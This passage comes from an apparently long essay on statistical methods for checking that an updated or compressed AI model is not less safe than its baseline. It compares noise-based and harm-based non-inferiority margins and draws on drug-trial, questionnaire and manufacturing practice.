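| Has a 5% chance of failing every prompt | About 160 |

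Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again, so the third model gives them far more opportunities than the first. A test of averages would treat all three as equally safe. The developer can also report the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe answer, using the same number of runs for both models.

### Runs that share a server, a judge or a day

Runs on the same day share whatever was unusual about the servers or the judge that day, so their scores may be close together and still all be wrong by the same amount. Adding more runs that day doesn't reduce this shared error.

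Suppose day-to-day changes in conditions shift the score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the developer tests the baseline on Monday and the candidate on Tuesday. In the running example, the actual standard error of the drop would be 0.80 points instead of 0.38. With a fixed margin of 2 points, a candidate whose true drop was exactly 2 points would pass about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

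Dependence can have a very large effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied related questions rather than related runs, but the mathematics is similar. The study repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems, each a variant of a fixed template. The scores on these sets had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals had almost the same width in both cases, so in the second case they contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

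Correcting the interval afterwards works poorly when there are few groups. Resampling whole groups instead of single questions raised coverage to 85% for the ten templates. But coverage was only 53% for sets of 40 programming tasks from two software projects, and zero for tasks from a single project. Data from one group contain no information about how groups differ, just as ten runs from one day can't show how much days differ.

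Qiu got better results by taking that information from a separate pilot. The pilot used templates based on 15 other questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same template. With this value, the formula for groups of ten widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% across the sets with several variants per template. A developer could similarly estimate the variation between days from records of earlier baseline runs.

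Evaluators should first check that the variation has no avoidable cause. In another of Qiu's experiments, the same formula fitted the scores well even though the problems had no known templates in common. The extra variation came from a changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels, and keeping the mix constant removed it. If scores differ between days, a changed setting may be the cause.

The best protection is to run both models on every day of testing. With two runs of each model on each of five days, the developer can calculate the drop for each day and then the standard error of those five drops. Any shift that affects both models equally cancels out. In the running example, the upper bound would be about 1.7 points instead of 1.56, because five daily drops give a less certain standard error than 20 separate runs. That small increase is worth accepting to remove an error that could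 double the real standard error.

### A changed judge or test program

If a developer scores the baseline with one judge and the candidate with another, the difference between the judges becomes part of the observed drop. Larsen's two judges differed by 6.6 points on the same answers. With the stricter judge scoring the baseline and the more lenient one scoring the candidate, a candidate that was 6 points less safe could appear slightly safer.

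Software faults can have even larger effects. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked it with different software, which suggested a bug in the program they had used to run the model. They also left out a mathematics benchmark for this model because a fault in how the software read the answers caused even the original to score close to zero. Two models that both score zero because of such a fault would appear equivalent.

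Statistical software can't repair a comparison between scores from inconsistent test procedures, and Chandrahas acknowledges this limit in *evalci*. The table of nine models he reanalysed doesn't show whether one organisation tested them all in the same way or took some figures from the companies that made the models.

If only the judge has changed, the developer can have the new judge score the baseline's saved answers, which takes less compute than running the baseline again. The developer should also recalculate s from the new verdicts, because a less consistent judge produces a larger standard deviation. If the prompts, the conversation template or the software that runs the model has changed, the developer needs new baseline runs.

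### Several benchmarks at once

A developer that uses eight safety benchmarks may want the candidate to pass all of them. This doesn't require a correction for extra false passes. If the candidate's true drop is too large on even one benchmark, it passes that benchmark's test at most 5% of the time, and the other seven tests cannot raise its chance of passing overall.

Requiring a model to pass all eight benchmark tests will often reject good candidates. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an unchanged model passes all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Raising that to 80% requires about 97% power per test, which takes roughly twice as many runs. Small true drops on several benchmarks would make passing even less likely.

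Tests for a significant drop have the opposite problem. Running eight independent tests at the 5% level on an unchanged model gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, so these tests do need a correction. Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine benchmarks into one test: pooling all the questions, finding the largest drop relative to its uncertainty, or combining the p-values.

The choice between pooling drops across benchmarks and testing the largest single drop can change the conclusion. One 8-bit version of Llama 8B had a pooled drop of 0.11 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.21), but the largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. In simulations, pooling worked best when a model had become worse on many benchmarks, and the largest-drop test worked best when it had become worse on just one. Neither test can replace a non-inferiority test on each benchmark.

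If a developer tests ten candidates at the 5% level, all with true drops equal to the margin, and releases any that passes, the chance of at least one false pass is about 40% if the tests are independent. Testing each candidate at the 0.5% level reduces this chance to at most 5%. The candidates usually share one set of baseline runs, so overestimating s, the baseline's run-to-run standard deviation, makes the margin too wide for all of them.

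Each benchmark has its own estimate of σ, so using several also makes it more likely that at least one margin is badly wrong. With five baseline runs on each of eight benchmarks, there is an 80% chance that at least one margin is too wide by 25% or more. With 30 runs on each, the chance is about 20%.

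## Can a margin set by noise let real harm through?

A basic objection to variance-based margins is that a developer could know the baseline's run-to-run standard deviation exactly and still not know how much harm is tolerable. Similarly, a doctor can't conclude that losing 4 kilograms is harmless just because a bathroom scale's readings vary by 2 kilograms.

In the running example, a margin of twice the standard deviation is 1.6 points, which allows unsafe answers to rise from 5.0% to 6.6%, an increase of about a third. A true drop of that size is much larger relative to the noise in use than on the 400-prompt benchmark, because noise averages out over many users. If the same million requests arrived twice, and they resembled the benchmark's prompts, the number of unsafe answers would vary with a standard deviation of about 160. A 1.6-point drop would add 16,000 unsafe answers, 100 times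 that standard deviation.

In drug trials, the within-subject standard deviation describes swings that a patient experiences, and it doesn't depend on how many volunteers the researchers enrol. The standard deviation of a safety score, however, changes with the number of prompts in the benchmark and describes variation that no user experiences.

In medicine, variability is a poor guide to danger. Some drugs are both variable and dangerous, and Paixão and colleagues point out that European regulators don't require low variability before classing a drug as having a narrow therapeutic index.

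### Detectable changes and important changes

Researchers who design health questionnaires have faced the same problem. A patient's score for pain or fatigue varies even when the patient's health is stable, and the *standard error of measurement* (SEM) measures this variation. Despite its name, it corresponds to a model's run-to-run standard deviation. The *minimally detectable change* is the smallest change in one patient's score that is unlikely to be noise. It is about 2.8 × SEM, which matches the repeatability limit for model scores.

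The *minimally important change* is the smallest change in a questionnaire score that patients or clinicians consider important. Researchers estimate it with an *anchor*, a criterion outside the questionnaire. For example, they ask patients how much better they feel, then check how much the scores changed among those who reported a small but important improvement.

The evidence reviewed in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) doesn't support some researchers' hope of skipping the anchor and always treating one SEM as the important change. The important change was close to one SEM in studies of asthma, chronic lung disease and heart failure, but 2.3 or 2.6 SEMs in studies of back, neck and leg problems. Part of the reason is that the first group of studies counted a slight change as important, while the second required a moderate or large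 one.

A similar range of multipliers in the running example would give margins from 0.8 to 2.1 points. Researchers could choose between the multipliers only because they had asked patients. De Vet and colleagues also note that the important change can depend on how ill the patient was at the start and whether they got better or worse.

A change can also be important without being detectable. *Score interpretation thresholds for the European Organisation for Research and Treatment* discusses this problem in a thyroid cancer questionnaire. Some of the questionnaire's scales have a single question with four possible answers, so the smallest change a patient can register is 33 points out of 100. If a change is large enough to matter to patients but smaller than the detectable change, the paper advises doctors to treat it as suggestive rather than confirmed. The equivalent for a developer is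 to test more rather than assume that a drop hidden by noise is harmless.

Manufacturers make the same distinction with two kinds of limit. *Control limits* usually lie three standard deviations on either side of a process's average, and the factory looks for a cause when a result falls outside them. *Specification limits* come from what the product has to do. A bolt, for example, has to fit its hole. A steady machine can make every bolt too thick without crossing a control limit. If the machine is erratic, engineers repair it or discard more bolts, because widening the specification wouldn't make the bolts fit.

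They also check whether the measuring instrument is precise enough for the specification. A common rule of thumb is that six standard deviations of measurement error should span less than 10% of the distance between the specification limits, and that more than 30% is unacceptable. When there is only one limit, the rule uses three standard deviations.

For a fixed tolerance of 2 points, even the 30% standard would require a standard error of 0.2 points for the drop, or about 32 runs of each model. A variance-based margin makes this check meaningless because, with k = 2, three run-to-run standard deviations always equal 150% of the margin, however good or bad the benchmark is.

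### The safest models get the largest relative allowance

If a developer applied the 1.6-point margin to a baseline that was 99.5% safe, unsafe answers could rise from 0.5% to 2.1%, more than fourfold. Recalculating the margin for that baseline would help, because a safer model's scores vary less. The table shows the largest possible margin at k = 2 on 400 prompts, assuming independent answers.

| Baseline safety score | Largest standard deviation | Largest margin | Unsafe answers at that margin | Relative increase |
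| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.6 | 30% rises to 34.6% | 15% |
| 95% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5% rises to 7.2% | 44% |
| 99.5% | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.5% rises to 1.2% | 141% |

As the baseline gets safer, the margin shrinks in points, but only in proportion to the square root of the failure rate, so it allows a larger relative increase in failures. A fixed margin of 2 points is worse in this respect, since at a baseline score of 99.5% it would allow the failure rate to rise fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%.

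Fixed margins in drug trials have the same weakness. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, collected the margins of 174 non-inferiority trials. Among trials that measured success or failure, the median margin was 10 percentage points. When the standard treatment worked more than 80% of the time, most margins allowed the odds of success to fall by half or more.

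### Noisier tests allow larger drops

A developer can widen a variance-based margin by making the benchmark less precise. Cutting it from 400 typical prompts to 100 doubles the standard deviation to 1.6 points and the margin to 3.2 points, so unsafe answers could rise to 8.2% and still be within the margin.

Suppose a candidate is truly 2 points less safe than the baseline, and the developer runs each model ten times and uses the combined bound with k = 2. The candidate has less than a 1% chance of passing on 400 prompts, but about a 34% chance on 100 prompts. With a fixed margin of 2 points, the chance would be about 5% in both cases.

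An inconsistent judge has a similar effect. The earlier baseline had 360 reliable prompts and 40 that it answered safely half of the time. If the judge reverses 3% of its verdicts at random, the standard deviation of that baseline's score rises from 0.8 to 1.1 points, and the margin rises from 1.6 to 2.3. The random errors also shrink the measured difference between the models, so a true drop of 1 point appears as 0.94. A margin of 2.3 measured points therefore allows a true drop of up to 2.4.

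Raising the temperature usually makes verdicts less stable, so a developer could get a wider margin by testing at a higher temperature than users will have. A developer could also loosen the standard without bad intentions by shortening a benchmark to save money, and would face a stricter standard if it paid for a better judge.

Poorly run drug trials can also make two treatments look alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial designed to show that a new drug is better can succeed only if it detects a difference, a built-in check that non-inferiority trials lack.

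The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes the scientific ideal as a trial with a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the trial can't tell the established drug from the placebo, its finding that the new drug is similar to the established one means little. An AI developer can run the same kind of check, without the ethical problem of withholding treatment, by including a deliberately weakened model whose safety is known to be unacceptable and checking that the test rejects it.

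### Small drops add up

If each accepted model becomes the next baseline, ten true drops of 1 point lower the safety score from 95% to 85%. Unsafe answers triple from 5% to 15%, although every drop was smaller than the margin.

A variance-based margin can speed up the decline, because scores tend to vary more as they fall further below 100%. If the standard deviation in the running example stayed at the same fraction of the maximum possible for each score, it would be 1.3 points at a score of 85%, and the margin would grow from 1.6 to 2.6 points. With ten runs of each model, the chance that a 1-point drop passes would rise from about 34% to 68%.

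Drug researchers call this problem *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A simulated company kept proposing updates to a program that classified patients as ill or healthy. The program was scored separately on recognising ill patients and healthy ones. An update had to be better on at least one score and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

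In one simulation, a company proposed updates to a program that each lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score it lowered. When the regulator compared each update with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates, and both scores fell from 79% to about 72%. When it always compared updates with the original program, both scores stayed at about 78%.

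A fixed reference also has a weakness, because a proposal can be much worse than the current version and still beat the original. In another simulation, the program started at about 70%, and the proposals improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing them only with the original let the approved program finish at 75%. Comparing them with every version approved so far kept the final scores at 80%. This policy also prevented the decline in the first simulation, though it approved large improvements more slowly.

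A developer should therefore keep the original model as a permanent reference, cap the total drop from it, and also compare each candidate with the safest model accepted so far. A candidate should take that model's place only if a test shows that it is safer. The US Government Accountability Office's *New Drug Approval* (2010) describes a similar practice for drugs. FDA officials told the office that later trials would most likely keep the original comparison drug unless the newer one had proved superior.

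GAO examined 18 approvals that relied on non-inferiority trials and found no evidence of bio-creep, but noted that trials without a placebo group can't directly measure how much benefit has been lost. A developer that still has access to the original model can measure the total loss by rerunning it.

Even with a fixed reference, a developer that tests many candidates still risks a false pass. Feng and colleagues limited this risk by dividing a fixed error allowance among the tests in each period. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such limits can fail if the data change over time. A developer that replaces its prompts should therefore test the original model on the new ones too.

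The average product can get worse even without a chain of updates. Gladstone and Vach simulated which treatments would have passed their 174 trials if 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard. With the median trial's margin and sample size, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse. The 56% depends heavily on the assumed 69%, but a similar or higher share of compressed models may be worse than their baselines, since compression discards information.

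### Failures that the average hides

If a candidate model newly fails ten prompts about weapons and newly passes ten about copyright, its score stays the same, so it can pass a test at any reasonable margin. The high churn in compressed models shows that this can happen.

A variance-based margin has another problem, because prompts that the baseline always refuses add nothing to the standard deviation. In the example with 360 reliable prompts and 40 uncertain ones, the whole margin comes from the uncertain prompts, but a candidate could use it up on the reliable ones. If the candidate always answered four of the reliable prompts unsafely, its score would fall by 1 point, and it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing with ten runs and about an 80% chance with 40 runs.

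The prompts with the most stable verdicts may also be the most serious. In Larsen's study, verdicts were far less stable on copyright prompts than on self-harm prompts, so a margin widened by noise on copyright prompts could let new failures on self-harm through.

Drug regulators once worried about a similar gap between averages and individuals. In 1990, two statisticians asked whether two drugs that were equivalent on average would also be equivalent for each patient who switched between them. The FDA adopted a test for this in 2001 but left it out of its 2003 guidance. Schall and Endrenyi explain that critics had found no published case of a copy passing the ordinary test but failing in patients. AI developers have no comparable record, and pooled safety scores have already hidden large changes, such as the 7.6-point fall on a bias benchmark that Gringras reported.

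A safety score can also rise while total harm increases, if the new failures are more severe. Suppose a candidate model corrects 12 mild failures but adds two severe ones that give working instructions for a weapon, and its safety score rises by 2.5 points. If the developer considers one weapon failure as bad as 100 mild ones, total harm has risen by the equivalent of 188 mild failures. The weight of 100 is debatable, but an ordinary safety score also uses weights, since it treats all failures as equally bad.

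The developer can reduce the problem by setting separate caps for serious and mild categories. For the most serious requests, a person should review every new unsafe answer, because a few dozen prompts can't rule out a very small increase in unsafe answers.

### The case for using noise

Defenders of variance-based margins can reply that fixed margins are often arbitrary. Paixão and colleagues, for example, call the European limits for narrow-therapeutic-index drugs arbitrary. The FDA told GAO that choosing the margin was the greatest challenge in non-inferiority trials. Gladstone and Vach suggest that some investigators may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of large trials.

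EFSPI (2025), the federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, complained about a 2010 draft in which the FDA asked for a margin based on clinical judgement. It called the choice of margin subjective and probably often not well understood. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the FDA still gave no new definition in the final version.

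These criticisms are fair, but a variance-based margin still requires an arbitrary choice of multiplier, which can't be derived from the noise. The result also depends on the developer's choices of prompts, temperature and judge, whose effects are harder for an outsider to see than a fixed number of points.

EFSPI's proposal to drop the clinical margin also concerned a different question, whether a new drug works better than a placebo. Someone updating a model wants to know whether the new version is nearly as safe as the old one. For comparisons of that kind, the European Medicines Agency's draft requires a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

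A stronger defence of setting the margin by noise is that nobody knows how benchmark points translate into harm. This makes a harm-based margin uncertain, but it doesn't make noise a better guide. Uncertainty about harm is a reason for more caution, which is why the EU Code calls for a safety margin. A noise-based margin would instead allow a larger drop when the benchmark is noisier.

Developers could also reduce the uncertainty with anchors, as questionnaire researchers did. They could ask experts to rate the consequences of a sample of unsafe answers, or check whether models with lower scores led to more confirmed incidents. Different anchors would probably produce different estimates, as they do in medicine. De Vet and colleagues cite researchers who recommend reporting a range, and a cautious developer could use its lower end.

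An unchanged model often fails a test whose margin is well below the noise, as the baseline did when tested against itself with a margin of 0.5 points. The usual remedy is more runs or more prompts of the same kind.

Collecting enough data isn't always practical. With a margin of 0.1 points, the developer would need about 800 runs of each model, or 320,000 answers from each. That may be practical for short refusals scored by software, but not for long tasks that people have to judge. When a trial can't feasibly be large enough, the European Medicines Agency's draft advises investigators to acknowledge that they can't demonstrate the result rather than invent an "arbitrary achievable margin". A developer in that position could keep the old model or release the new one to a small group under close monitoring.

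### Let harm set the cap

An intermediate approach uses harm to set the largest acceptable drop and variability to plan the test. Suppose a product receives 200,000 requests a month that resemble the benchmark's prompts. The developer considers how serious the failures are and how well other safeguards would catch them, and decides it could tolerate 1,000 more unsafe answers a month. Dividing 1,000 by 200,000 gives a cap of 0.5 percentage points. If the baseline model answers safely 95% of the time, this cap allows 10% more failures, about the same as the relative tolerance in Zhou's toxicity study.

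Developers shouldn't use the new model's expected benefits to raise this cap in advance. In the European Medicines Agency's draft, drug investigators likewise can't use assumed advantages, such as convenience, to justify a larger margin. Regulators may accept a modest loss of effectiveness later, once the trial has demonstrated the advantage. Similarly, a developer can weigh a compressed model's proven savings against its measured loss of safety, but it should do so openly and as a separate decision.

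Variability then determines the number of runs. With a cap of 1 point and a standard deviation of 0.8, the baseline and the new model each need about 9 runs to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing. If the developer cut the benchmark from 400 prompts to 100, each would need about 33 runs. Each model would still have to produce about 3,500 answers, so the shorter benchmark would barely reduce the work and wouldn't loosen the standard.

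Noise is also useful for deciding when to investigate, as control limits are in a factory. The developer can combine an ordinary significance test, which shows whether a drop is detectable, with the non-inferiority test against the cap:

| | Upper bound on the drop is below the cap | Upper bound reaches the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No detectable drop** | Accept | Don't accept yet; plan a larger test |
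| **Detectable drop** | Accept, look for the cause and track the total drop | Don't accept; fix the model or plan a larger test |

The drop in the running example is detectable, and its upper bound is 1.56 points. The developer would accept the candidate and look for the cause of the drop if the cap were 2 points, but would not accept the candidate if the cap were 1 point.

A stricter version sets the margin at the smaller of the cap and 2σ. The candidate would fail this rule, just as it narrowly failed the combined test earlier. The stricter version suits changes that should have no effect on the answers, such as a move to new servers, where even a harmless drop suggests a fault. For an update with real benefits, it can reject a drop that the developer already judged tolerable. It also restores some of the incentive to make the benchmark noisier, although noise can no longer push the margin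 above the cap.

Capping the drop resolves the main objection, because noise can't increase the amount of harm allowed. It also resolves the complaint about unchanged models when the developer can collect enough data. Someone still has to judge how much harm is acceptable, and a cap on the drop in the average score must be combined with separate limits for severe failures and a fixed reference to prevent drift.
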